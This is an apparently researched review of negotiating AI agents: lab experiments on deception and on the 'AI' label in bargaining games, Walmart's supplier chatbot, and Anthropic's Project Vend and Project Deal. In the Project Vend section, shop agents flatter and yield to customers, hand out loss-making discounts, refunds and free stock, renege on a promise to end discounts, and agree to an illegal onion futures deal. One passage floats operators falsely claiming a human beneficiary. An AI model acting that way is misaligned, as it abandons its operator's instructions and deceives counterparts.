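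Experience explains part of this difference. Among people who imagined negotiating in person, those with more experience approved more of deception, but experience made no significant difference among those who imagined programming an agent. Imagining an agent therefore mostly changed the answers of less experienced people. In USC Viterbi's *When Bots Do the Negotiating* (2020), Gale Lucas, one of the researchers, says that they may lack confidence in these techniques or feel uncomfortable using them, "but they have no problem programming an agent to do that". The second study found a gap of similar size (4.00 against 3.74), but it was not significant in the smaller sample of 173 people (p = 0.18).

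By contrast, an earlier paper by de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018), *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented by autonomous agents*, found that people treated others more fairly when they programmed an agent than when they acted directly. One explanation was that planning ahead makes people think about general principles such as fairness, which they may forget when deciding on the spot.

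Mell and colleagues think the disagreement could come from the form of the instructions. In the earlier experiments, people had to say how their agent should respond to every possible offer. People who have to decide whether to accept 50, 40, 30 and 20 per cent of a sum keep seeing what each choice would leave for the other side, but they don't have to think about the other side's share when they tick a box allowing their agent to exaggerate its alternatives.

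The two sets of studies also measured different things, since approving of deception is not the same as making an unfair deal. A user could let an agent hide its bottom line and still have it propose an even split. In the first two studies by Mell and colleagues, nothing was at stake because nobody negotiated. But if the explanation about instructions is right, it matters for language models, because users usually give them general instructions, such as to bargain hard or be friendly, which are more like the questionnaire than a complete list of responses.

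### How a tough opponent changes people

In the second study, the researchers also asked people whether their past negotiations had been pleasant. The answers were unrelated to approval of deception until the researchers adjusted for the amount of experience. After the adjustment, people with worse memories of negotiating approved of deception more. A correlation that appears only after an adjustment is weak evidence, so in the third study the researchers controlled the experience themselves. They had published part of this experiment two years earlier, in Mell, Lucas and Gratch's *Welcome to the Real World*.

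Participants first chose tactics for an agent that would negotiate for them with other people. They then spent ten minutes negotiating with what they believed was another participant's agent. It was actually one of the four agents described above, each either tough or fair and either nice or nasty. Afterwards, participants could change the instructions for their own agent.

| Opponent's offers | Deception score before | Deception score after | Change |
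|---|---|---|---|
| Tough | 4.10 | 4.32 | +0.22 |
| Fair | 4.30 | 3.99 | −0.31 |

The difference between the two changes was statistically significant (p = 0.02), and tone again made no difference. Willingness to deceive fell significantly after a fair negotiation (p = 0.03), but its rise after a tough one was not significant by itself (p = 0.16). The data therefore give better support for fair treatment reducing willingness to deceive than for tough treatment increasing it, which is the effect Mell and colleagues emphasise in the abstract and discussion.

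Even the overall result may be somewhat inflated. By chance, the people assigned a tough agent started with a score 0.20 lower than the others. Extreme scores tend to move back towards the average when people are retested, so the groups' scores would have moved a little closer together even if the agents had no effect. The gap of 0.33 after the negotiation would not have been significant on its own. The missing participants may also have skewed the result, since people who ran out of time with a fair agent may have been the ones it annoyed most.

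The tough agents never lied, hid their preferences or misstated their alternatives, yet people who negotiated with them became relatively more willing to have their own agents do such things, so the effect, if it is real, isn't simple imitation. Losing points doesn't seem to explain it either, because the result held after the researchers adjusted for the score. They suggest that people wanted to answer hard bargaining with hard tactics and did not distinguish between toughness and deceit. But their agents would have used these tactics on strangers, not on the owner of the tough agent. An aggressive agent could therefore make negotiations worse for people it never negotiated with, and a fair one could make them better.

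### Language models and the power to persuade

Unlike a scripted agent, which can only repeat prepared lines, a language model can tailor its anger, excuses or requests for favours to what the person has just written. This could make the same tactics more effective, but the model could also say something that reveals them. GPT-5's results against the business students in *PieArena* can't show which is more likely, because the researchers did not vary its tactics.

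The evidence that language models can persuade people is stronger outside bargaining. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Because people gave real money, the donation result can't be dismissed as a change in questionnaire answers.

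Raising a donation differs from bargaining. A potential donor decides alone whether to give and how much, and the fundraiser doesn't have to give anything up. In a negotiation, both sides can refuse or make counter-offers, and an agent that wants one thing usually has to concede another. The donor may also come to care more about the cause during the conversation, whereas participants' point values in the bargaining experiments were fixed.

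Persuasion can still affect bargaining by changing what people believe. A person who becomes convinced that the agent has a better offer elsewhere will accept less, even if their own payoffs stay the same. A persuasive model might therefore gain most from claims the other side can't check. Researchers could test the effect of persuasion by having separate software set every offer, then comparing what people concede when the model argues for the offers in its own words with what they concede when the same offers come without argument. If people conceded more with the arguments, the arguments would be the cause.

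### Which tactics have causal support

The experiments support some of the leagues' winning tactics much better than others.

| Tactic | Evidence from experiments |
|---|---|
| Extreme opening demands and slow concessions | Increased the agent's share in one experiment that kept tone separate |
| Fixed-pie lie | Won points while seeming honest, but pushing further left people dissatisfied |
| Asking for a favour and returning it | Asking raised joint points, and generous offers raised the agent's share |
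| Keeping preferences secret | Lowered both sides' points |
| Anger or rudeness | Mixed, with little sign of a benefit when people know they face a computer |
| Getting people to overpay for a favour | None, as it rests on Equalist's results in 2018 |
| Claiming a false BATNA | None, as it rests on Pilot's victory in 2020 |
| Dictating how people state their preferences | None, as it rests on Draft and Dona in 2019 |

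The last three tactics may well work, but the only evidence for them comes from the leagues. That evidence is strongest for Draft and Dona's approach, since two teams succeeded with different versions of it.

A simple experiment could test whether people give back more than a favour was worth. An agent could give 5 points to some people and nothing to others in a first negotiation, then make the same request of both groups in a second. The test would be whether the people who received the points gave over 5 points more than the others.

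## Laboratory experiments on knowing that the counterpart is an AI

In the 2013 anger experiment by de Melo, Gratch and Carnevale, everyone bargained with the same program, but only people who believed that another participant controlled it made large concessions when it showed an angry face. People's beliefs about their counterpart can therefore affect how much they concede, even when its behaviour stays the same.

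Replacing a human negotiator with an AI usually changes more than people's beliefs about their counterpart. The AI may also make different offers, and its winnings may go to its owner, a company or nobody, whereas a human opponent keeps their own. Experiments that compare human and AI counterparts have produced conflicting results, partly because some changed only one of these three things and others changed all of them.

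### The ultimatum game

Many of these experiments use the ultimatum game, which *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) traces to a 1982 paper by Güth and colleagues. A proposer offers a responder part of a fixed sum, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A purely selfish responder would accept any amount above zero, and a selfish proposer who knew this would offer as little as possible. In practice, proposers offer about 40 per cent of the sum on average, and responders often reject offers below 20 per cent.

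A rejection in the ultimatum game is informative because it costs the responder money. Someone who turns down $1 out of $10 gives up $1 to stop the proposer from getting $9. Offers are harder to interpret, since a proposer may offer 40 per cent out of fairness or fear of rejection. To separate the two motives, researchers use the dictator game, in which the other player can't refuse. People usually give less in that game, so fear of rejection explains part of their generosity in the ultimatum game.

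The amount of money at stake also affects how often people reject offers. Polachek and colleagues describe an experiment in north-east India in which the sum ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or about 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. Responders became less likely to reject low offers as the sum grew. Most of the experiments on AI counterparts use small sums, so they may show more rejections than negotiations over a house or a salary would.

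*Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* describes a 2003 experiment by Sanfey and colleagues in which people rejected unequal offers from a person more often than unequal offers from a computer. They still rejected many of the computer's offers, even though nobody would have received the computer's share and a rejection couldn't punish anyone. Some people seem to dislike an unequal split whoever is on the other side.

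### The same ten cents from a person or an AI

*Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers told 626 people that they would play one round of the ultimatum game for $1, either with another participant or with a recently developed AI. In fact, everyone played the responder and saw the same offer of 10 cents, with 90 cents for the proposer. Of those who thought the offer came from an AI, 49.2 per cent accepted it, compared with 37.5 per cent of those who thought it came from a person (p = 0.003). The true difference is probably between about 4 and 19 percentage points.

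No AI took part in the game, so an AI's behaviour can't explain this result. The researchers think that people see AI as guided by reason and become more calculating in response. In a separate survey, 100 people rated how a typical AI and a typical person make decisions, on a scale from 1 (feeling) to 9 (reason). The average rating was 8.35 for the AI and 4.33 for the person. In the game, people who thought they had faced an AI also rated the proposer as more rational, and these ratings could statistically account for the difference in acceptance.

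However, participants gave the ratings after deciding. The researchers acknowledge that someone who had just accepted 10 cents may have called the proposer rational to justify the choice. They also mention that people may expect less fairness from an AI, or hold it less responsible for being unfair.

Another possible explanation is that responders assume nobody will really get the AI's share of the money. Suppose responders dislike falling behind and, as in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, subtract a fraction α of the gap between the two payoffs from their own payoff. If the responder is offered 10 cents and the other side keeps 90, the gap is 80 cents, so anyone with an α above 10/80, or one eighth, will reject the offer. A responder who assumes that nobody gets the AI's 90 cents sees no gap and will accept, because 10 cents is better than nothing. If only about one responder in eight reasoned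 this way, that would be enough to produce the difference in the experiment, even if none of them had any opinion about how rational AI is.

Leaving people to guess where the money goes seems to affect how they behave. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*, which summarises research by von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, reports that people who are told nothing about a machine's payoffs form self-serving beliefs and show the machine little consideration.

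### Paying to avoid an AI

In an experiment with 480 participants, Erlei, Das and colleagues (2022, *For What It's Worth*) let responders choose to bargain with a person, a person who had an AI decision aid, or an autonomous AI acting for a person who took no part. Most chose a human opponent. Responders also demanded more to reach a deal with the autonomous AI.

The researchers paid participants for accurate predictions of how each opponent would behave, and used these predictions to work out which proposer each responder expected to earn the most from. Most responders who expected to earn the most from a human proposer chose one. Those who expected to earn the most from the AI overwhelmingly avoided it, giving up money by their own estimate. A person received the proposer's share even when the AI made the offer, so responders weren't avoiding the AI just because it had no use for the money.

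People seem to object less to an AI that works for them. *Impact of Algorithmic Decision Making on Human Behavior*, by Erlei, Awounang Nekdem and colleagues, reports earlier ultimatum experiments with 1,178 participants. It found that people were willing to use an AI decision aid whose workings they couldn't see, and made better decisions with it.

Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024), in *Ultimatum bargaining*, found much less reluctance to deal with algorithms. They compared human opponents with algorithms that imitated people, maximized their own gains or came with no explanation. Participants generally made and accepted similar offers with all of these opponents, but they were more willing to forgo a higher payoff when a person would receive the algorithm's earnings.

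One difference between the two experiments is that Erlei and colleagues let people pick an opponent. Someone may prefer to deal with a person but still treat an AI no differently once they have to bargain with it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because responders in that experiment also held out for better terms from the AI.

### Three stages against GPT-5.4

Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, used a longer game with up to three offers. In March 2026 they brought 78 people, mostly students, to a laboratory in Osaka to divide 100 points in each of ten rounds. Player 1 makes the first offer. Player 2 can refuse it and make a counter-offer, which Player 1 can refuse before making a final offer. If Player 2 refuses the final offer, both get nothing. Each stage of delay multiplies Player 1's points by 0.6 and Player 2's by 0.4, so waiting hurts Player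 2 more.

Two perfectly selfish players can work out the result by reasoning backward from the last stage. There, Player 1 could keep nearly all 100 points, worth 36 after two delays. In the middle stage, Player 2 must therefore offer Player 1 at least 60 points, because 60 × 0.6 = 36. That leaves 40 points, worth 16 to Player 2 after one delay. So Player 1 should open by offering 16, and Player 2 should accept.

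A third of the participants played with each other. Another third played with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, knowing that its points would not count towards anyone's pay. The rest also played with GPT-5.4, but each had a 50 per cent chance of being paid according to their own result and a 50 per cent chance of being paid according to what the AI had earned in the same role against somebody else. Points that a participant left to the AI could therefore become another participant's pay. The researchers did not point this out, because they didn't want to prompt people to be generous.

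They tested five predictions, and counted any offer that gave the responder less than 50 points as unfair.

| Prediction | Result | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| People agree sooner with a person than with an AI | Average final stage 1.31 with a person, 1.22 with the AI (p = 0.528) | No |
| People offer less to an AI | Average opening offer 38.2 to the AI, 41.7 to a person (p < 0.001) | Yes |
| People accept fewer unfair opening offers from an AI | 86.0% accepted from the AI, 85.3% from a person (p = 1.000) | No |
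| People offer an AI more if a person may benefit | 38.3 with a beneficiary, 38.2 without | No |
| People accept more unfair opening offers from an AI if a person may benefit | 97.6% with a beneficiary, 86.0% without (p < 0.001) | Yes |

People also agreed with the AI slightly sooner when a person might benefit (p = 0.044).

The p-values in the table overstate the evidence because the 130 opening offers or responses in each group came from only 26 people, who each made several decisions. Regressions that account for these repeated decisions still support both positive results. The estimated gap in opening offers is 3.8 points (p < 0.01), and the rise in acceptance is significant at the 5 per cent level.

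The rise in acceptance is hard to explain unless participants cared somewhat about the beneficiary. GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of exactly 40 points in 253 of 260 cases, so the two groups received almost identical opening offers. The payment rule also halved the chance that a participant's own result would count, which reduced the expected loss from rejecting an offer and should have made rejection more common. Instead, rejections of opening offers fell from 18 out of 130 to 3. In the survey afterwards, most people in this group showed that they understood the rule, though many said it had little influence on their decisions.

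Fu and colleagues point to Player 1's strong position to explain why the beneficiary did not make proposers more generous. A proposer who expects the other side to accept 38 points has a selfish reason to offer no more, and a small chance of helping a stranger may not outweigh it. A responder lacks this advantage, and rejecting the AI's offer may cost the beneficiary money.

The comparison between a person and the AI without a beneficiary is less clear, because the AI also bargained differently from people. When GPT-5.4 rejected an opening offer, it offered Player 1 an average of 58 or 59 points, close to the 60 that a selfish calculation gives. People in the same position offered 19 to the AI and 27 to another person. But GPT-5.4 gave up points to turn down low offers, as people do and a selfish player would not. In 40 of 41 cases, its counter-offer would have earned it less than the offer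 it had refused.

People who opened against the AI averaged 56.3 points, compared with 51.4 for those who opened against a person. Their lower offers explain part of this gain. The AI's mild counter-offers probably explain some of the rest, because they gave people a good option after a refusal. In 11 of the 130 negotiations between two people, neither side earned anything.

### People labelled as AI

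Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, removed AI behaviour from the experiment by having people make every decision. They put 2,234 people from the United States into groups of three and labelled some players "AI" and others "Human". Players saw their two opponents' labels but not their own.

Each group played ten rounds with the same members and labels. In each round, the three players had up to two minutes to divide 12 points, without talking, by moving on a grid. Any two players could settle the division by holding the same position for ten seconds, even if that left the third with nothing. Each point was worth 25.5 pence at the start and steadily lost value until it was worth nothing at the end, so everyone had a reason to hurry.

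Half of the groups read that the AI players were independent agents trained on human play. The others read that some players might have delegated their decisions to such an agent. The researchers registered five predictions in advance.

| Prediction | Result | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Players labelled AI earn less | 72.5 pence per round, against 87.9 for players labelled Human | Yes |
| Players prefer partners labelled Human | With one opponent of each label, players labelled Human made 62.9% of their two-player deals with the Human opponent, and players labelled AI 52.8% | Partly |
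| Players labelled AI get lower first offers | About 0.73 of a point lower | Yes |
| Players keep more when their partner is labelled AI | 5.37 points with an AI partner, 5.26 with a Human one (p = 0.089) | Not clearly |
| The gap in earnings is smaller if the AI acts for a person | 14.8 pence for delegates, 16.0 for independent agents | No |

In groups that included both players labelled AI and players labelled Human, those labelled AI earned about 18 per cent less. They were left out of deals more often, but worse terms account for 71 per cent of the gap. Players labelled AI were part of the final deal in 83.5 per cent of rounds and earned an average of 87.3 pence when they were, compared with 88.2 per cent and 99.6 pence for players labelled Human. The difference of 4.7 percentage points in inclusion, multiplied by the average payoff of about 93 pence, explains 4.4 pence of the gap. The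 difference of 12.3 pence in payoff, multiplied by the average inclusion rate of about 86 per cent, explains the other 10.6 pence.

Even when all three players joined a deal, those labelled AI received about 11.7 pence less per round. An earlier experiment by Baranski and colleagues with the same kind of game found that women earned less than men, but mostly because other players excluded them from deals.

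The fourth prediction concerns exploitation in the narrow sense, where a player profits from the partner's label. The evidence for it is borderline. The preregistered one-sided test gives p = 0.044 for points but p = 0.076 for money, and the stricter two-sided tests are not significant.

The opening offers suggest why a player's own gain is hard to detect. In groups where everyone was labelled Human, players offered each opponent an average of 3.02 points and kept 5.96. When one opponent was labelled AI, players labelled Human offered that opponent an average of 2.39 points, offered the Human opponent 3.33 and kept 6.28. The offer to the AI-labelled opponent was 0.63 points lower than in the all-Human groups, but the proposer kept only about half of that difference and offered the rest to the Human opponent.

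The gap did not shrink noticeably over ten rounds, even though the supposed AIs played exactly as people do. It was 22.3 pence in groups with two Human labels and one AI label, and 11.7 pence in groups with one Human label and two AI labels.

Because the researchers assigned the labels by a fixed rotation and people played every position, differences in bargaining ability probably don't explain the results. The main weakness is dropout. About a third of the 3,249 people who joined a group did not make it into the analysis, and the paper doesn't report whether dropout differed by label. Among those who stayed, 9 per cent said afterwards that they had doubted whether the AI players were AIs. If those people ignored the labels, the true effect of believing the labels is slightly larger than the measured one.

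### Why the findings conflict

The table below sets out what differed between the conditions in each experiment.

| Experiment | What the counterpart did | What people thought it was | Who received its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* | Same offer | Person or AI | Another participant, or unstated for the AI |
| Erlei and colleagues | Could differ, but the researchers recorded what people expected | Person, person with an AI aid, or AI | A person in every case |
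| Ozkes and colleagues | Differed | Person or algorithm | Varied separately |
| Fu and colleagues, person against AI | Differed | Person or AI | The other participant, or nobody |
| Fu and colleagues, AI with and without a beneficiary | Nearly the same | AI in both cases | Possibly another participant, or nobody |
| Godazgar and colleagues | People played every position | Human or AI | Unstated for independent agents, a person for delegates |

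The experiments by Godazgar and colleagues and in *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* best isolate the effect of the AI label, since no AI took part in either. For the effect of who benefits, the clearest test is the second comparison by Fu and colleagues. None of these experiments isolates the effect of the AI's behaviour, which would require people to face different strategies under the same label and with the same beneficiary. Ozkes and colleagues came closest by varying the type of algorithm, and they found no general effect.

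An AI's behaviour could still matter a great deal, because language models differ widely. Polachek and colleagues had ten models act as proposers in the ultimatum game. Four always offered a larger share than people had in the experiment in India, two always offered less, and the rest varied with the size of the sum. DeepSeek-R1's most common offer was a single rupee. A study comparing people with an AI may therefore get a different result with a different model.

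In the experiments by Fu and colleagues and by Godazgar and colleagues, people offered less to a counterpart they took for an AI than to one they took for a person, and having a human beneficiary didn't clearly reduce the difference in either study. Fabian Dvorak and colleagues found something similar in a larger project. According to PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026), more than 3,000 people played five two-player games in which an AI could make choices that affected other people's earnings. Fu and colleagues report that proposers in Dvorak's ultimatum game offered less when a language model decided for the responder.

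The studies' results differ more on what people accept, and the size of the offer could be one reason. People are split on whether to accept 10 cents out of a dollar, so a small change in attitude can change many decisions. Most people accept 40 points out of 100 from anyone, so the label has less room to make a difference. The Osaka result is also imprecise. Even if every decision had come from a different person, the true difference in acceptance could be as much as nine percentage points in either direction.

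Repeated play may also change how people respond to an AI's offers. Fu and colleagues cite an experiment by Borthakur, Diep and Plaks in which people played the ultimatum game repeatedly and rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a person. The single 10-cent offer had the opposite result. In a repeated game, a rejection may teach the other side to offer more, and people may think an AI is easier to train. The 10-cent experiment had only one round, to rule out this motive. Fu and colleagues used ten rounds, but GPT-5.4 had no memory of earlier rounds.

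Small samples alone could make the results of different experiments conflict. Godazgar and colleagues found an earnings gap of 0.44 standard deviations. An experiment with 26 people in each group would detect a true difference of that size only about 35 per cent of the time, so a finding of no difference from such an experiment is weak evidence that people treat an AI and a person alike.

People may also judge a machine by different standards depending on whether it decides how to split money or responds to an offer. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) measured which actions people consider socially appropriate. Participants applied different norms to machines than to people when judging how they split money, but considered it no less appropriate for a machine to reject an offer than for a person.

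### Accepting less from a machine and taking more from it

The 10-cent experiment shows how an agent's operator could profit from the AI label. A proposer who keeps 90 cents and has a 37.5 per cent chance of acceptance earns 34 cents on average. With the AI label, the chance is 49.2 per cent and the average is 44 cents. A fairer offer would probably earn more. In a different game, which allows only a rough comparison, GPT-5.4 kept 60 points out of 100 and people accepted about 86 per cent of the time, an average of about 52 points before counting anything it earned after a refusal.

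A buyer may also push back less against an algorithm's price. Fu and colleagues describe experiments by Shen and Jin in which consumers moved their counter-offers less when an algorithm had made the offer, because they thought the algorithm was better informed. The effect was strongest among people from poorer backgrounds. The purchases were imagined, so the buyers had no money at stake.

In another study that Fu and colleagues review, Chen and Huang had people play retailers who bargained with language models over supplies. Most results resembled those of bargaining between people. The models obtained higher wholesale prices when the retailer carried the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. The higher prices may reflect how well the models bargained rather than what the retailers thought of them.

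There is more evidence for exploitation in the other direction, with people taking advantage of the AI. People made lower offers to an AI in Osaka and to players labelled AI in the United States. Borthakur and colleagues also found that people were less likely to reject an unequal offer in their own favour when it came from an AI. In the survey by Fu and colleagues, people who had bargained with the AI reported less anger and disappointment than those who had bargained with a person. They were also slightly more likely to say that they had probed for the lowest offer their counterpart would accept, though the evidence for this difference was marginal.

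Researchers have called this tendency algorithm exploitation. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports that when people know whether their counterpart is an AI agent or a human, they cooperate significantly less with the AI, but that this exploitation does not occur in every culture.

In *How does AI distribute the pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) found that language models playing the proposer in the ultimatum game gave up a large share of the total payoff, and an even larger share when the responder was human. The models in the chip-trading game described earlier also often gave more than they asked for. A person facing an agent this generous can do well without any special tactic, and may do better by opening low, as the participants in Osaka did.

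The loss may fall on a person the agent represents. In the groups where Godazgar and colleagues described the AI players as delegates, those players earned 73.0 pence per round and the other players earned 87.8. If real delegates were treated the same way, an agent would have to raise its user's earnings by about 20 per cent to make up for the label. The beneficiary effect in the Osaka experiment suggests that an operator could recover some of this loss by telling people, truthfully or not, that a person depends on the agent's earnings, at least when the agent is making the offer.

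## Negotiating agents in commercial use

Companies that use negotiating agents rarely run controlled experiments, so their reports seldom show what a human negotiator or a different agent would have achieved in the same position. The reports can show that an agent closes real contracts, or that customers persuade it to make deals that lose money. Most of the figures come from companies that use or sell the agents.

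### Walmart's smaller suppliers

*How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, Harvard Business Review, 2022) describes the best-known case. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers. About a fifth had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because hiring more buyers to bargain with them would have cost more than it brought in. In January 2021, Walmart Canada began a pilot in which a chatbot negotiated by text with people at these suppliers. Pactum supplied the software. Fortune (2021) reported that Pactum's co-founder Martin Rand had taken a Harvard negotiation course taught in part by Chris Voss.

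Walmart had hoped for deals with 20 per cent of the suppliers in the pilot, and the chatbot reached them with 64 per cent. Walmart saved an average of 1.5 per cent on the spending it negotiated and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. By the time the article appeared, the chatbot was closing agreements with 68 per cent of the suppliers it approached. *Understanding Walmart's Automated Supplier Negotiations* notes that Michael DeWitt, who wrote the article with three others, was a Walmart vice-president. The figures therefore come partly from the buyer.

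The savings are measured against terms that nobody had negotiated, so they can't show whether the chatbot bargains better than a person. Walmart didn't need the chatbot to be better, since the alternative was no negotiation. The deal rate is also hard to compare with those in the leagues, because a supplier that turned the chatbot down would normally still have its existing contract, whereas a league participant who failed to agree got only their BATNA.

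Walmart's buyers had to decide beforehand which trade-offs the chatbot could accept. Changing payment terms can save the buyer money without producing an overall gain. Suppose a supplier with $100,000 of invoices borrows at 12 per cent a year and the buyer borrows at 5 per cent. If the buyer pays 15 days later, it saves about $205 in interest, but the supplier pays about $493 more, so the change costs the two sides $288 together. If the buyer instead pays 15 days earlier in return for a $300 discount, which is an example of logrolling, the buyer gains $95 and the supplier $193. Paying later is worthwhile only if the supplier gets something else it values, and how often that happened can't be determined from average savings.

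Three out of four suppliers reportedly prefer negotiating with the AI to negotiating with a person. Sourcing Sense attributes this figure to data from Walmart and Pactum, and explains that most of these suppliers previously had no chance to negotiate. They may also have hesitated to criticise a system that a large customer had just introduced. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* describes automated negotiation in general less favourably. Suppliers want to compete on more than price, and those without a contract often suspect that the buyer is using the process only to get lower prices from its current suppliers.

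Accounts from more independent sources describe how companies use these systems but give less detail on results. MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* summarises a 2025 article by the academics Elena Revilla and Maria Jesus Saenz. At the shipping company Maersk, the AI got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier, and a human expert approves the final agreement. Walmart lets its system settle replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval. According to MIT Supply Chain Management, the article draws on more than six years of research, including company case studies. Case studies of leading companies can explain how a system works, but they are less likely to include companies that tried one and gave up.

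How much a company risks by removing human approval depends on the model. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 supply negotiations between language models, without the safeguards that companies normally add. The buyer and seller bargained over quantity and payment, but only the buyer had information about likely demand. The weakest of the nine models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of cases, the middle group in 0.6 per cent and the strongest in none. Liang and Xu conclude that a company using a weak model needs software that checks the profit on every contract. No people took part, so the figures exclude any losses that a human supplier might cause by arguing with the model.

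### A shop that customers talked into losses

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a detailed account of such losses. In 2025 it had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, were to make a profit, with a warning that the model would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on the company's Slack.

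Customers persuaded Claudius to hand out many discount codes, and Anthropic found that Claudius then let other people use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave away items from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind.

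One employee asked why Claudius gave Anthropic staff 25 per cent off when they made up 99 per cent of its customers. Claudius praised the point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. A discount of that size can turn a profit into a loss. A drink that the shop buys for $2 and prices at $2.50 would sell for $1.88 after the discount.

Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to agree to requests. Unlike a rule-based agent, Claudius had no firm minimum price. It had only an instruction to make money, which it had to weigh against whatever the customer had just written.

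Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the company used newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records, check prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive, partly to stop the discounts.

After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items by half. However, refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop the whole price of an item, while a discount cost it only part. Cash turned down more than 100 of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. The shop may have become profitable despite having Cash as its chief executive. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, and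 Anthropic thinks they shared many of the same weaknesses.

Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedure. It told Claudius to research the cost and delivery time of a new product before quoting a price, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic waits. Loss-making weeks became rare. The company did not test these changes one at a time, and its customers had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, so it's unclear from the figures how much any single change helped.

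Some customers had moved on to other tricks. One asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash agreed to 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. The shop would pay the difference if the market price rose, and the customer would pay it if the price fell. At a market price of 90 cents, the shop would have owed $100. Neither agent objected until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

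Anthropic then gave reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* the set-ups from both phases to test in their newsroom. The reporters talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and its entire stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). So the tactic also works for people outside the company that built the model. But both groups were trying to make the agent fail and, like the participants in the 2025 HAN pilot, could try as often as they liked. Ordinary customers would probably cost a shop less, though a few determined ones could still take all its stock.

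An AI-run shop can lose money for reasons other than bad bargaining. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (September 2026) relayed a report that a store run by AI from Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, was losing money quickly because it had hardly any customers and little worth buying.

### Field trials in which agents bargain for people

In December 2025 Anthropic ran an office marketplace with a comparison group, described in *Project Deal* (2026). Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each received an agent with $100 to spend. The agents then bargained with each other without consulting anyone. In the version where employees actually exchanged the goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

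The market shows what people notice when an agent represents them badly, but not how a person fares against an agent, because agents negotiated on both sides. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
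|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The median price was $12, so a difference of about $2.50 is considerable. The price estimates are less reliable than the result in the first row because they cover only items that sold and because the stronger model may have found better trading partners.

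Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 is even, and people with the stronger agent rated theirs at 4.05. But 28 people had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, and when they ranked the results without knowing which agent had produced them, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's. With so few people, the true share preferring Opus's results could be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent, so many people may have noticed a difference that the survey was too small to detect.

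Participants who asked for aggressive bargaining did not get significantly better prices. But they chose their own instructions and also set higher asking prices, so they may have differed from the others in other ways. In a September 2026 sequel, 201 employees at six offices traded books through agents whose instructions were assigned. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half also had to make sure that everyone got a book they liked. Colliander (2026) reports in *AI ska förhandla din lön* that the ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while switching from Haiku to Opus brought a gain six times as large.

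Anthropic sells both models and charges more for Opus, so it has an interest in this finding. Liang and Xu found two limits to it. When models from different companies bargained, the more capable one did not always take more, and the strongest Qwen model was the weakest seller. Instructions also mattered when they told each agent how patient to be, explaining 90 per cent of the variation the experiment could account for in how the surplus was divided. An order to wait changes which offers an agent accepts, whereas an order to be ruthless may mostly change its manner.

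The book trial also measured how well an agent knew the person it represented. According to Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), participants ranked ten books, and their agents ranked the same books after a five-minute chat. The agents put 61 per cent of the pairs in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but also found that missing information about participants held the market back more than poor trading did. In the leagues, by contrast, agents had an exact table of points to work from.

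### How far consumer agents haggle with people

The personal agents that AI companies sold in late 2026 can send email and make purchases, so they can haggle with a seller by message. From what is visible, they mostly search, compare and buy at the listed price. No public trial seems to have measured how often general-purpose agents get a lower price from a human seller, or how much lower it is.

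Sellers can also prevent negotiation by refusing to deal with agents. Some online retailers accept shopping agents, but others, including Amazon, have blocked them, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026).

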